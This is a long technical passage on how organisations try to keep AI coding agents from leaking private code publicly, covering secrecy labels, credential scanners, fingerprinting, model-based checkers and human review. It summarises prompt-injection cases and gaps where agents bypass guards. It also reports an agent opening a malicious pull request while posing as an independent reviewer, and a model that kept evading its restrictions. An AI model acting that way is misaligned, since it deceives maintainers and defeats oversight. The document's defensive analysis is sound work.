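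The simplest remedy is to start a new session for each issue. This resets the label, so the system blocks only the reply to the fifth issue. But the agent has to reread the project's code and instructions 30 times, which costs money, and anything it saves for later sessions has to keep its label.

An agent could also read private data last, or pass the question to a separate agent that answers yes or no, as FIDES does. These options require a person or program to recognise in advance which tasks need private data. Many don't, since an agent can answer most questions about a public library from the library's own code.

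Label spread is also useful because it shows an organisation which jobs mix public and private material. If the check refuses a workflow's writes every day, the workflow's author can check whether the agent needs to read the private repository. If it doesn't, a narrower token that excludes that repository solves the problem permanently.

### When labels are wrong

Labels that are too strict block harmless work. In March 2026, GitHub's daily audit of its own filtering found that the gateway marked all workflow information and job logs as secret, even when they came from public repositories. Agents couldn't read logs that were open to anyone on the internet, so an agent assigned to explain failed tests couldn't have done its job.

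A simple fix made the label depend on whether the repository is public. GitHub merged it on 24 March, but workflows were still downloading a version without it. According to GitHub, a later release replaced the single "secret" tag with a separate tag for each private repository. With only one tag, the gateway couldn't have distinguished payment data from fraud data, so an agent allowed to handle either would have been allowed to handle both.

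Labels that are too loose are harder to notice because nothing stops working. The guard has to know about every GitHub tool and whether it reads or writes, so each new tool creates another chance for a mistake. On 18 April, GitHub fixed the guard's handling of a tool for changing an issue's fields, which the guard had not properly classified as a write. GitHub's *Releases* says this gap could have let the tool bypass the integrity rules. GitHub also lists five other gaps in the guard's coverage that an earlier release closed.

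Labeling data only by its repository's visibility also marks private items in a public repository, such as draft security advisories, as public.

Tags can themselves leak information. To help with debugging, the gateway offers a page that shows each agent's current tags without asking for a password. The tags contain the names of private repositories, so anyone who can reach the page can see those names. GitHub warns operators to expose the gateway only on trusted networks.

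### Releasing data on purpose

The strict rule would stop an agent from publishing any part of a public manual it writes for a private product. A usable system therefore needs "declassification", a way for an authorised person to remove a secrecy label.

On 12 July, GitHub added a setting called `private-to-public-flows` that lets workflow authors relax its restrictions on private data. Setting it to "allow" turns off both the forced limit on reading and the check on write targets. Authors can instead list services to exempt from the check on write targets, which leaves the limit on reading in place. GitHub rejects a list that names a service the workflow doesn't use, so a typo produces an error. Strict mode rejects "allow" but accepts a list, so a strict workflow may still send private data to public places through an exempted service.

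Both forms are coarse. The manual's author would want to release one paragraph about a new feature and keep the code behind it private, but the setting releases whatever the agent sends on every run until somebody changes it. For integrity, a maintainer can approve a single issue by adding a label. An equivalent for secrecy would let an authorised person approve one finished text for one destination, and any later change to the text would cancel the approval.

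The setting is in the workflow's own file, so anyone who can edit that file can turn the protection off, even if they shouldn't be the one to decide what gets released. Someone who maintains a public documentation site, for example, may not have the authority to publish the payment team's code. A stricter system would let only a private repository's owners remove its tag.

### What the gateway doesn't see

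The gateway can label only what passes through it. If a workflow has copied a private repository to the machine, the agent can open the files with shell commands, and no guard tags them. The agent's label stays empty, so a public comment containing the code would pass the check. GitHub lists SSH keys, configuration files and workflow logs among the places an agent with shell access can search for credentials.

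GitHub has extended the tracking to gh, so the gateway can intercept the requests gh sends to GitHub and apply the same rules to them. In April, the gateway recognised about 25 kinds of request to GitHub's main interface. By July, it recognised about 50, plus around 15 kinds of query to a second interface. The tracking covers private files that an agent fetches with gh, but not copies it opens from the disk.

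A system could account for private code on the disk by giving the agent the tags of every private repository on the machine from the start. That would protect the repositories, but it would again restrict the agent based on what it could read, even if it had opened no private files. More precise tracking would need labels on every file and running program. Even then, a build that mixes public and private code would produce files with the private label, and an agent that read them would take on that label.

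In the earlier cases, the outcome depends heavily on what passes through the gateway. The table treats each case as if the current rules had been on and the agent's GitHub tools had gone through the gateway, which wasn't true of the Pac-Man and PixelLeak agents. Nobody has published a rerun of these cases with the rules on.

| Case | Would secrecy rules stop it? | Would integrity filtering stop it? |
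|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man attack | Yes, because the agent couldn't combine private reading with a public pull request | Yes, because the planted issue came from an outsider |
| GitLost | Yes, because the tools couldn't fetch the private README | Only if the issue's text reached the agent through the gateway |
| Comment and Control | No, because the agent took credentials from the machine | Only if the attacker's text reached the agent through the gateway |
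| PixelLeak | Only if the agent had no other way to reach GitHub | No, because there was no attacker |

A filter on the agent's reading tools has no effect on text that reaches the prompt another way, as the pull request's title did in Comment and Control. In PixelLeak, the agents had a developer's full login on a laptop, so they could have created the public repository without going through a gateway. A company that wants to use secrecy labels on laptops therefore has to take the login away from the agent first and make the gateway its only route to the code host.

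## Can a filter recognise private code in a comment or a diff?

A filter can recognise an access key in a known format or a long passage copied from code that the company has indexed. It is much less reliable with paraphrases, screenshots and passwords that look like ordinary words. A filter checks only the text the agent is about to publish, such as a comment or a diff (the list of lines that a change adds and removes). Unlike a secrecy label, it can be used even when the company has no way of tracking what the agent has read. But text alone doesn't show where it came from, which limits every kind of filter.

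### Looking for credentials

The simplest filters search for credentials by their format. Many services issue keys with a fixed prefix and length, so a program can find them with a text pattern that ordinary prose or code rarely matches. GitHub's secret scanning searches material already on GitHub, while push protection checks a push before GitHub accepts it.

GitHub (2025) extended this check to its remote MCP server, which it hosts for users. When an agent requests an action in a public repository, the server scans the request and blocks it if it contains a credential. According to GitHub's documentation, the protection also applies to private repositories covered by its Advanced Security product, even when push protection is off in the repository's own settings. Users can override a block, which is reasonable if the credential is a dummy used in a test.

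GitHub says the scan covers issues, commits, pull requests and new files. The MCP server scans every input to its tools in public repositories, so it should also catch a key in a comment or a pull request description. But it can't check a comment that the agent posts with gh, because that request doesn't go through the server. It's less clear whether the scan covers gists. The release that introduced it also gave agents tools for gists, but GitHub describes the scan as covering public repositories, and a gist doesn't belong to a repository. GitHub has a separate scan for secret gists, but it reports a credential only after the gist exists, so it can't prevent the leak.

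An agent can also send its changes to GitHub's scanner before committing them. GitHub previewed the tool for this in March (GitHub, 2026) and made it generally available in May (GitHub, 2026). The agent uses the tool when its prompt or instructions tell it to. That helps a careful developer, but an agent following a stranger's instructions may never run the scan.

GitHub warns that the MCP scan "won't stop non-secret data leaks", so twenty lines of payment code with no credentials in them would pass. A credential filter sometimes catches leaked code by luck, because private code often contains credentials. GitGuardian (2025) found at least one credential in 35 per cent of the private repositories it scanned. But the filter blocks the leak only if the published lines include a credential, and most lines of code don't.

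### Passwords that look like ordinary words

Credential filters also miss many credentials. In November 2026, the security company Apiiro published a study of a settings file that Claude Code keeps in each project. When a developer approves a command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the exact command in this file, including any password in it. Claude Code tells Git to ignore the file, but only on that developer's machine, so Git won't ignore it when somebody copies the project to another computer.

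According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the file on GitHub, 1,122 of which contained at least one secret. Apiiro then ran two widely used scanners, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, on those 1,122. The third and fourth rows of the table are calculated from the other three.

| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks flagged the file | 564 | 50% |
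| TruffleHog flagged the file | 643 | 57% |
| Both flagged it | 300 | 27% |
| At least one flagged it | 907 | 81% |
| Neither flagged it | 215 | 19% |

Each of the two scanners missed over 40 per cent of the files, often different ones, so running both catches many more. According to Apiiro, quoted by Cybernews, scanners look for a vendor's prefix or a long random string, while a password typed into a database command is "an ordinary word in an ordinary command line". Of the 1,379 secrets in the files, 379 were database passwords. GitGuardian described the same weakness in 2025, when credentials without a standard format made up more than half of the leaks it detected.

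The comparison includes only files where Apiiro had found a secret, so it leaves out anything Apiiro missed. The reports omit how many false alarms the scanners raised. Apiiro didn't test whether the credentials still worked. Neither scanner is GitHub's, so the results don't measure push protection.

GitGuardian's count also covers these files if people have since deleted them. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian found 31,088 distinct credentials uploaded to GitHub in these files between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, and that 5,343 of them worked when detected. The monthly number fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, and GitGuardian doesn't know why.

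Anthropic and GitGuardian disagree about how the files became public. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, said people must have created and uploaded the exposed files by hand, because Claude Code excludes the ones it creates. GitGuardian checked about 3,000 cases and found that every secret was in a rule with exactly the form that the permission prompt writes.

For this leak, a simpler filter that checks only file names works better. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* recommends a rule that rejects any push adding a file with that name, whatever it contains. The rule therefore blocks a password in that file whatever its format. But it doesn't check changes to a file already in the repository, and it doesn't stop an agent from writing the same password in its notes or a comment.

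### Fingerprinting the company's own code

To recognise private code rather than credentials, a filter needs a copy of the code, or at least a compact record of it, to compare against. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes one way to make that record. Winnowing is best known for its use in MOSS, a service that finds copied programming assignments.

The method works like this:

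1. Clean the text by removing differences that don't matter, such as spaces and capital letters. For code, the program can also replace every variable name with the same symbol.
2. Take every overlapping piece of *k* characters. The first piece starts at the first character, the second piece at the second character, and so on.
3. Convert each piece into a number, called a hash. Identical pieces always get the same hash, and with large enough hashes, different pieces almost never do.
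4. Slide a window of *w* consecutive hashes along the text. In each window, keep the smallest hash, or the one furthest to the right if there is a tie.
5. Store the hashes kept, called fingerprints, with their locations.

The paper gives an example with 17 hashes and windows of four. The first six windows are:

| Window | Hashes | Which one it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77, 74, 42, 17 | 17 |
| 2 | 74, 42, 17, 98 | The same 17 |
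| 3 | 42, 17, 98, 50 | The same 17 |
| 4 | 17, 98, 50, 17 | The second 17 |
| 5 | 98, 50, 17, 98 | The second 17 |
| 6 | 50, 17, 98, 8 | 8 |

Neighbouring windows usually keep the same hash, so the 14 windows in the full example keep only 5 of the 17 hashes.

To check a comment, the filter fingerprints it the same way and looks for its fingerprints in the stored set. A match means the comment and the private code almost certainly share a piece of *k* characters.

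Winnowing also guarantees that it will find any copied passage of at least *t* characters, if the window size is

*w* = *t* − *k* + 1.

A passage of *t* characters contains exactly *w* pieces, so its hashes fill one window. That window is identical in the private file and in the comment. The program chooses which hash to keep based only on what is in the window, so it keeps a matching hash from each text.

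Suppose a company chooses pieces of 25 characters and wants to find every copied passage of 60 characters or more. The window is 60 − 25 + 1 = 36 hashes. On random data, winnowing keeps a fraction 2/(*w* + 1) of the hashes, here 2/37 or about 5.4 per cent. At that rate, a codebase of 10 million characters produces about 540,000 fingerprints. With eight-byte hashes, the size Schleimer and colleagues used, the fingerprints take up about 4 megabytes, not counting their locations.

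Simpler ways of choosing which hashes to keep lose the guarantee. If the program kept every twentieth hash, adding one character at the start of a file would shift the position of every original hash, and a copy might share no fingerprints with the original. If it instead kept only hashes divisible by some fixed number, using the same amount of storage, a given 60-character passage would have no fingerprint about 13.5 per cent of the time, even on random data. Real text can be worse. In a test on 500,000 web pages, Schleimer and colleagues found a stretch of over 29,900 characters in which this second method kept no hashes.

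Winnowing can't match anything shorter than *k* characters. In this example, it misses a copied 20-character name and may miss a 40-character passage. A smaller *k* would catch shorter copies but also flag more common phrases. Replacing all variable names with one symbol lets the filter recognise a copy with renamed variables, but it also makes unrelated code look more alike, so it probably requires a larger *k*.

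### When public and private code overlap

Schleimer and colleagues wrote that in their experience with MOSS, false matches appeared to be "non-existent", meaning that two texts with matching fingerprints really did share a passage. That isn't enough for a leak filter, because a comment can share a passage with private code without revealing anything private.

Private repositories often contain public code. A private copy of an open-source project may be almost identical to the public version. If 9.5 million of a company's 10 million characters of code come from the public project, about 95 per cent of the fingerprints describe code that anyone can read. An agent that quotes the public project in a bug report would then set off the filter nearly every time. Licence notices, framework-generated code and examples copied from manuals also appear in both public and private repositories.

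The company can avoid most of these alarms by leaving public code out of the index. It first collects the hash of every 25-character piece of the public code that it uses. Then it keeps, in each window, the smallest hash that isn't in the public collection, both for its private code and for the comment. A copied passage of 60 characters still causes a match as long as at least one of its 36 pieces appears only in private code. (It would be simpler to select fingerprints as usual and delete the public ones afterwards. But then a window might have kept only a public piece, and the filter could miss a passage that was otherwise private.)

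If the company builds the public collection automatically from its own public repositories, a leaked file that nobody has noticed will enter the collection too, and the filter will let further copies through. The private index also goes out of date, so it won't match a function that a developer wrote this morning. The index is itself sensitive, because anyone who obtains it can test guesses about what the private code contains.

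Even a filter with an up-to-date index of private code can't determine whether someone has permission to publish that code. When a company publishes one of its private modules for the first time, every line matches the index, just as it would in a leak.

### Rewritten and paraphrased code

Clone detectors are programs that look for duplicated code, including copies that somebody has edited. Schleimer and colleagues describe an early method by Baker, which matches two passages if consistently renaming the variables makes them equal. This is stricter than replacing every name with one symbol, which would make "price times quantity" match "price times price" even though no consistent renaming turns one into the other.

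Another approach measures how similar two texts are instead of looking for shared pieces. SCAM, an older system that Schleimer and colleagues mention, represents a document by the words in it and calculates the distance between documents. Newer systems use embeddings. A model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, and its developers train it so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. For two lists *u* and *v*, a common measure of similarity is

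cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The filter raises an alarm if the similarity between a comment and any private passage is above a chosen threshold.

An embedding can link a passage to a paraphrase that shares no 25-character piece with it. But similar meaning isn't evidence of copying, because two programmers who each write a function to check a date will produce similar code even if neither has seen the other's.

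The problem is worse in the payment example, because a good public answer and a bad one may both be similar to the private code. Both are about the same function and error, but the good answer explains the crash without quoting the payment code, while the bad one reveals how the payment system works. If the company lowers the threshold to catch more paraphrases, it will also block more good answers.

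A company considering such a filter should test it on its own code. It could copy some private functions, rename their variables, translate them into another programming language and summarise them in English. The test should also include harmless replies about the same functions, because a filter that finds every renamed copy may still be useless if it blocks them too.

### Asking a second model

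A language model can evaluate a comment in context, which a fixed pattern can't do. The threat-detection job in GitHub Agentic Workflows uses a language model to check the agent's requested writes. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the job starts automatically in any workflow with safe outputs unless the workflow's author turns it off.

The model receives the workflow's instructions, the text of the requested writes and a file with any proposed code changes. It gives a yes-or-no answer on each of three problems:

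- prompt injection, meaning signs that someone has manipulated the agent
- leaked secrets, such as keys and passwords
- malicious changes to the code, such as a hidden way in for an attacker

A single "yes" makes the workflow fail and blocks its writes. An error in the check, such as a network failure, also blocks them, so an attacker can't publish something by crashing the check.

None of the three answers listed in GitHub's April 2026 documentation covers private code that contains no credentials. An author can add instructions, such as a list of internal project names to look for. But the files GitHub lists for the job don't include the private repositories, so the model has nothing to compare a quoted passage with. It has to rely on clues like an internal server address or a confidentiality notice, and twenty lines of payment code may contain neither. A check on the agent's output also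 failed in GitLost.

By default, the job uses the same AI engine as the agent, so text that misled the agent may also mislead the checker, particularly if an attacker has influenced the output the checker reads. Authors can choose a different engine or add ordinary programs, such as TruffleHog, as extra steps. A fingerprint search could be one of these steps if the company is willing to put its index on the machine that runs the job.

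Large code changes can make the check time out. One fix GitHub suggests is to shorten the content before it is sent to the model, but whatever was cut would go unchecked.

The safe-output system also applies fixed rules to each write. GitHub's account of the security design lists steps that moderate content and remove secrets, such as removing web addresses. An attacker can't use persuasion to bypass a fixed rule, but the rule only removes what its author thought to include.

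### What gets past them

The table compares the four kinds of filter on five possible leaks. The answers are judgments based on how each method works, not test results.

| What the agent publishes | Credential patterns | Fingerprints | Similarity search | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A key in a known format | Yes | Sometimes, if the key is in the indexed code | Unlikely | Probably |
| Twenty copied lines of private code | No | Yes | Probably | Only if something marks them as private |
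| The same lines with new variable names | No | Yes, if the cleaning step removes names | Probably | Only if something marks them as private |
| A sentence describing an unfixed bug | No | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| A screenshot of an internal page | No | No | Not if it compares only text | Only if it can view the image |

A pattern or fingerprint matches only the forms its designer anticipated. Someone who leaks code on purpose can first transform the text so that it no longer resembles the original, as the attack on Copilot did with credentials.

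Summaries of private code are difficult for a filter to recognise, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. If an agent writes in its own words that the payment system retries a failed charge without checking for duplicates, it reveals a serious bug without quoting any code.

Schleimer and colleagues point out that hashing small pieces of a file doesn't work for images, because two nearly identical pictures can be stored as completely different data. Extracting the text from a picture would help a filter recognise a screenshot of code, but it would help less with screenshots like those in PixelLeak, where the layout of an unreleased page may be the secret.

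A filter can also miss a file that an agent publishes in small pieces. If it examines each comment separately, it won't find a match in any piece shorter than 25 characters. The company could count matches across all of an agent's recent writes, but each piece would still have to be at least that long to match. The filter also can't match a sequence of issue labels, because the labels contain no code to compare.

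### A hundred false alarms for each leak

Even a filter that is right 99 per cent of the time can be nearly unusable if leaks are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 public writes a day, one of which leaks private code, and a filter detects 99 per cent of leaks but wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless writes. Each day it would catch at most one leak and raise about 100 false alarms (1 per cent of 9,999).

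In general, if *p* is the share of writes that are leaks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Here, just under 1 per cent of alarms are real. If an employee spends five minutes on each alarm, the false ones take more than eight hours a day. People who see a hundred false alarms for every real one will probably start approving the flagged writes without looking.

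Credentials are easier to filter for than private code because they leak more often. TechRadar's *Over 29 million secrets were leaked on GitHub in 2025* cites GitGuardian's finding that about 3.2 per cent of commits made with Claude Code leaked a secret, roughly twice the usual rate on GitHub. GitGuardian sells secret detection, and its figure comes from all kinds of public projects, so a particular company's rate could be quite different. The comparison below applies the same filter to both cases.

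| In 10,000 writes | Private code | Credentials, at GitGuardian's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 1 | 320 |
| Leaks caught | 0.99 | 317 |
| False alarms | 100 | 97 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1% | 77% |

When leaks are rare, reducing false alarms matters more than catching every leak. A company's agents might make about 10,000 writes a day, one of which leaks private code. A filter that catches half the leaks and wrongly flags one harmless write in 100,000 would then raise a false alarm about once every ten days. About five in six of its alarms would be real, so the company could let it block writes automatically.

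### Which filters are worth running

Credential scanning is worth running on every public write because a key in a known format is easy to recognise and almost never belongs in public. A company can also block the names of files that should never leave its machines.

A company can make its private code easy to recognise by putting the same unusual marker at the top of every private file. A filter that blocks any public write containing the marker would raise very few false alarms. It would catch an agent that copies a whole file unaltered, but not one that quotes twenty lines from the middle.

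A filter can use fingerprints to catch longer quotations if it requires several matches from the same private file before it blocks anything. Twenty lines of 40 characters each contain about 42 fingerprints at the settings above, and a 40,000-character file contains about 2,160. A threshold of ten would let a shared line or two through and still stop most twenty-line copies. The company would have to set the exact threshold by testing it on past comments it knows were harmless.

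GitHub designed the MCP server's refusals so that agents can act on them. This works well for credentials, because an agent can delete the key and post the rest. But an agent told that its comment is too similar to private code might reword the comment until it passes, and the new version could reveal just as much. It is safer to end the run after that kind of block, as GitHub's threat-detection job does.

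Similarity searches and model-based checks raise too many doubtful alarms to be used to block ordinary comments automatically, unless tests on the company's own writes show otherwise. They are more useful for choosing which writes a person should review first.

Fingerprints can also help find leaks that have already happened. A company that searches its employees' public repositories, as Glow recommends, could compare them with its private index and would find copied code even in a repository whose name doesn't suggest it contains company code. Winnowing reduces the number of lookups in a large search, because the company can use a wider window for the public files than for the index. With a window of 100 hashes, the search looks up only about 2 per cent of the hashes in each public file and still finds every copied passage of 124 characters or more.

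## Why does human review of agent pull requests not prevent leaks?

Outsiders can read a pull request in a public repository before anyone reviews it. The reviewer decides whether the project accepts the change, but by then the code and its description may have been public for hours. Review before publication can prevent leaks, but it delays every public write and takes a reviewer's time.

### When a pull request becomes public

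Suppose the agent investigating the crash in the company's public library copies twenty lines of private payment code into its fix and explains them in the pull request. The times below are invented, but the order is realistic.

| Time | What happens | What outsiders can now read |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent pushes a branch | The code, the commit messages and the branch name |
| 10:00:05 | GitHub's public event feed lists the push | A record that points to the new commit |
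| 10:01 | The agent opens a draft pull request | The title and description |
| 10:02 | GitHub emails people who follow the repository | A copy of the description in their inboxes |
| 10:06 | The automatic tests finish | The test logs |
| 10:10 | The agent answers a question in the thread | The comment |
| 15:00 | A maintainer starts the review | Nothing new |
| 15:20 | The maintainer spots the payment code and closes the pull request | All of the above |

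The maintainer reviewed the pull request well and kept the payment code out of the library, but the code had already been public for five hours and twenty minutes. Opening the pull request as a draft blocked merging but did not hide the code.

The event feed is the public record that UpGuard used to find Shai-Hulud's repositories. Brizinov explains in *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets* that the feed requires no login and lists events within seconds. GH Archive, a project GitHub doesn't run, has been saving the feed for more than a decade. Comments also end up in archives, including the one Nakibly and Babo searched.

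Even a quick reaction may achieve little, as OpenAI found when it closed its model's contest entry after other contestants had read it.

Review works better against malicious code than against leaks, because malicious code usually does its damage after somebody merges it. Willison (2026) describes an incident from July, when the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing models with their safety filters off. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 opened a malicious pull request in a real open-source project, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. Another user warned publicly that the change contained malware, and the attack failed. A similar warning about private code would come after the code was already public, and would tell more people where to find it.

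### Closing, editing and deleting

Closing a pull request leaves its text on the site. Editing a comment doesn't fully remove the original text either, because GitHub keeps earlier versions. SSW's *Do you know how to completely remove confidential information*, a guide from a software consultancy, explains that clicking "edited" next to a comment shows its history. Somebody has to delete the version that contains the private text, and for the main text of an issue, this may require GitHub Support. If an agent notices its mistake and edits the payment code out of its comment, the code is still in the comment's history and in the inboxes of everyone who received the comment by email.

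Commits are harder to remove. Git identifies each commit by a hash, a string of 40 characters calculated from its contents, and a branch is essentially a pointer to its latest commit. If a developer pushes a bad commit, the usual remedy is a force-push, which moves the branch back to an earlier commit. People who copy the repository after that don't get the bad commit, but GitHub still has it as a "dangling commit", and anyone who knows the hash can open it in a browser. GitGuardian's *Demystifying GitHub Cached Views* points out that after a force-push, the pull request still mentions the removed commits.

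### How strangers find deleted commits

Truffle Security drew attention to this problem in the summer of 2024. Its chief executive, Dylan Ayrey, told IT Brew's *Watch out data from deleted GitHub repositories might remain online forever* (2024) that people expect a fork to be a completely separate copy of a repository. In fact, GitHub groups a repository and its forks into a network that shares Git data. Leon, in *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub*, describes three consequences:

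1. Someone forks a public repository, pushes a commit to the fork and deletes the fork. Anyone can still open the commit through the original repository.
2. Someone deletes a public repository that has a fork. Commits pushed to the original after the fork's creation remain readable through the fork, even if the fork's owner never copied them.
3. A company has a private repository and a private fork of it with extra features, then makes the first repository public. Everything pushed to the fork before that day becomes readable through the public repository.

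Even a careful review can miss the third case. An engineer might read every branch of the repository before making it public and find nothing wrong, because the extra features are on branches of the fork.

Leon also looked at three popular repositories owned by a large AI company and found 40 working access keys in deleted forks.

A stranger can guess the hash, because GitHub accepts as few as its first four characters if only one commit matches, and there are only 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations of four. A program that tries them takes a day or two per repository, according to Brizinov, who in 2025 found a faster way using GH Archive. When a force-push only moves a branch back, GH Archive records it as a push with no commits, along with the hash of the commit the branch pointed to before. Brizinov collected these records from 2020 onwards, downloaded the commits and searched them for credentials.

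The search found thousands of secrets that still worked. One was a GitHub token with administrator access to every repository of Istio, a networking project that Google and IBM use. An attacker could have used the token to put malicious code into Istio's releases. The project revoked it after Brizinov reported it. Truffle Security's *How to scan force pushed commits for secrets* estimates from the same data that tens of millions of dangling commits are publicly accessible.

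Leon and Brizinov both searched for credentials, so their results don't show how much private source code is in dangling commits. But GitHub keeps these commits whatever they contain.

### What GitHub will remove

GitHub told Leon in 2024 that the network worked as designed. GitHub still warns in its current documentation that commits can remain after a fork is deleted, and its *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility* confirms Leon's third case.

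Leaked data can be removed, but the process is slow. According to GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository*, the owner first rewrites the repository's history on their own machine and force-pushes it. The owner can't change GitHub's record of past pull requests, so they must then ask GitHub Support to delete those pull requests' references to the data, clear the cached pages and erase the data from storage. Support does this only if no fork still refers to the data. Otherwise, the owner has to persuade each fork's owner to remove it, and GitHub won't provide their contact details.

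When private information is in someone else's repository, GitHub suggests contacting the owner first, for instance by opening an issue there. In a public repository, anyone could read that issue and learn of the leak.

Support also refuses to help if changing the leaked credential would remove the risk. That is reasonable for a password, because changing it makes the leaked copy useless. A company can't do this with source code. If a competitor has read how the company's payment system decides which charges to refuse, the company can only redesign the system or accept that the competitor knows.

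GitHub warns that the cleanup can reveal what the owner wanted to hide, because someone with an older copy of the repository may notice that its history has changed and compare the two versions. If a colleague updates an older copy in the usual way and pushes, the deleted commits also return to the repository. An agent that keeps a working copy between tasks could do the same, so a company should delete those copies as part of the cleanup.

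### What reviewers look for

Reviewers mainly check whether a change fixes the bug, passes the tests and fits the rest of the project. The pull request seldom shows whether a passage came from a private file. If an agent includes twenty lines of private payment code that explain the crash, the reviewer may even become more confident in the fix.

Many reviewers also lack the knowledge to answer that question. The library's maintainers may never have seen the payment code. The payment engineers might recognise it, but they don't normally review changes to the library. If the agent contributes to another organisation's project, the reviewer is an outsider, so the code has leaked as soon as they read it.

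The standard view of a pull request doesn't show everything the agent published, because it only compares the final version of the branch with the project's main version. If the agent added a private file in its first commit and deleted it in its third, the file doesn't appear in that comparison, but anyone can open the first commit and read it. A reviewer would have to check each commit to find it.

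In PixelLeak, the reviewers had the leaked screenshots right in front of them, but the pictures showed exactly what they had asked to see.

A company can test its own reviewers by putting invented "private" passages into some pull requests in a private repository, counting how many the reviewers report, and telling them about the test afterwards. Half the reviewers could get a short reminder to check where quoted text comes from. If the reminder makes a large difference, the problem is mostly inattention. If it makes none, the reviewers probably can't tell private text from public text, and more diligence wouldn't help.

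### How much there is to review

Reviewers have far more to read than they did a year ago. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reported that people merged 43.2 million pull requests a month in 2025. At GitHub's conference in October 2026, Willison photographed a slide showing 220 million a month, about five times as many. Agents started over 40 per cent of pull requests in September, up from 17 per cent in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (2026).

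The Japanese technology site behind @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026) gives further figures from the same GitHub report:

| | With an agent | No agent detected |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that change several files | About 87% | 79% |
| Merged within two weeks, February 2026 | 83% | About 86% |
| Merged within two weeks, September 2026 | 90% | About 86% |

Projects accept agents' pull requests slightly more often than people's, although the agents' tend to change more files. The higher acceptance rate may reflect improvements in the agents during 2026 rather than reviewers becoming careless. The figures include private repositories, where most pull requests can't leak anything publicly.

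Many of these pull requests probably have no independent reviewer. Willison says that most changes to his own projects now come as pull requests that Claude Code or Codex opens for him and that he merges when he is satisfied. The only reviewer is then the person who instructed the agent, and a developer who didn't think about confidentiality when writing the task may not think about it during review either.

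GitHub has compared the volume of machine-written issues and pull requests to a denial-of-service attack on human attention, @IT reported in March 2026. A denial-of-service attack makes a website unusable by sending it more requests than it can answer. GitHub has since let maintainers cap how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, restrict pull requests to collaborators or turn them off, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source collaboration is growing worldwide and putting pressure on maintainers* (2026). These controls can give reviewers more time for each change, but they don't prevent leaks, because the agent has already pushed its branch to a public fork by the time a project refuses its pull request.

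### Writes that never reach a reviewer

Pull request review covers only changes that somebody proposes to merge. A comment goes straight into the thread, a gist has no review step, and an employee's personal repository has no reviewer unless the employee appoints one.

Each push to a public repository publishes its contents immediately, whether or not a pull request follows. GitHub received 3.35 billion pushes in September 2026 (Kumari, 2026, *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*), or roughly 15 for every pull request merged. This ratio doesn't measure how much is published without review, because many pushes go to private repositories and one pull request can take several.

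Material can stay in an unreviewed repository until an outsider finds it. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported in May that a contractor for the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had maintained a public repository containing credentials for government cloud accounts and many internal systems. A researcher at GitGuardian had alerted the news site. An agent's public repository in an employee's account would be just as easy to overlook, though this case did not involve an agent's pull request.

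### Approving each action

A person can prevent a leak by checking the write before the agent makes it. Many agents running on a developer's machine can ask for permission before each action, which would have given the developers in PixelLeak a chance to refuse.

Developers get too many approval requests. Suppose an agent takes 60 actions to fix a bug, and only the last two publish anything. A developer who has to approve every action will approve 58 harmless ones, such as reading a file or running a test, before the first one that could leak code. After so many harmless requests, people start approving without reading, or choose "Always Allow", as Milanta and Beurer-Kellner say many users do.

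The scope of an "Always Allow" approval depends on what the program saves. If it saves the type of action but not the repository, a developer who allows comments while working in a private repository also allows them in public threads. Claude Code's "Yes, and don't ask again" is narrower when it saves the exact command, because a comment with different text would need a new approval.

Even an attentive developer can approve a leak if the request doesn't show what the command will do. A request to run gitshot on an image looks like a request to upload a picture, not to create a public repository. A request to run a script shows the script's name but not the commands inside it, one of which may publish something.

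A better system would request approval less often and show the developer more each time. It would let the agent read files, run tests and write to private repositories with the same readers, but make it wait for approval whenever a write would reach new readers. The developer in the example would get two requests instead of 60. Each would show the full text, the destination and who can read it, with no "Always Allow" option. The software that decides when to request approval has to run outside the model, because an agent that misjudges who can read a repository would also misjudge when to ask.

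The agent must also have no way to publish without the developer's approval. If it can reach GitHub through another program on the laptop, it can try to publish that way after the developer refuses, much as OpenAI's contest model kept trying to get around its restrictions.

### Approving the finished text

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the workflow's owner can require a person to approve the agent's safe outputs before a separate job carries them out. The reviewer then reads the exact comment or change that the job will publish.

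Reviewing pull requests interrupts people less than approving each action, because nobody has to sit with the agent and one reviewer can go through a morning's requests together. The reviewer also sees the whole result, whereas each step of a leak may look harmless on its own. In the payment example, reading a private file and answering an issue are both normal, but a reviewer who sees the finished answer can ask where the twenty lines came from.

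Some projects have a maintainer approve the start of an agent's run, which is different from approving its output. The maintainer checks a stranger's contribution before the agent sees it, which can stop an obvious injection. But the maintainer hasn't seen what the agent will write, so this check doesn't prevent a leak that the agent causes by itself. Isbarov and colleagues left this method out of their tests.

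The text awaiting approval also needs to be stored privately. Anyone can read the workflow logs of a public repository, so if the workflow prints each request in its log, the private code is public before the reviewer decides. A company should check for this with a harmless test message before it relies on the approval step.

### Private mirrors

For code changes, a company can move the whole review to a private repository. GitHub has released a beta version of an open-source program for this, the Private Mirrors App. The app creates private copies of public projects, called mirrors, and keeps them up to date. A contribution goes through these stages:

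1. The agent pushes its branch to the mirror and opens a pull request there, which only people with access to the mirror can read.
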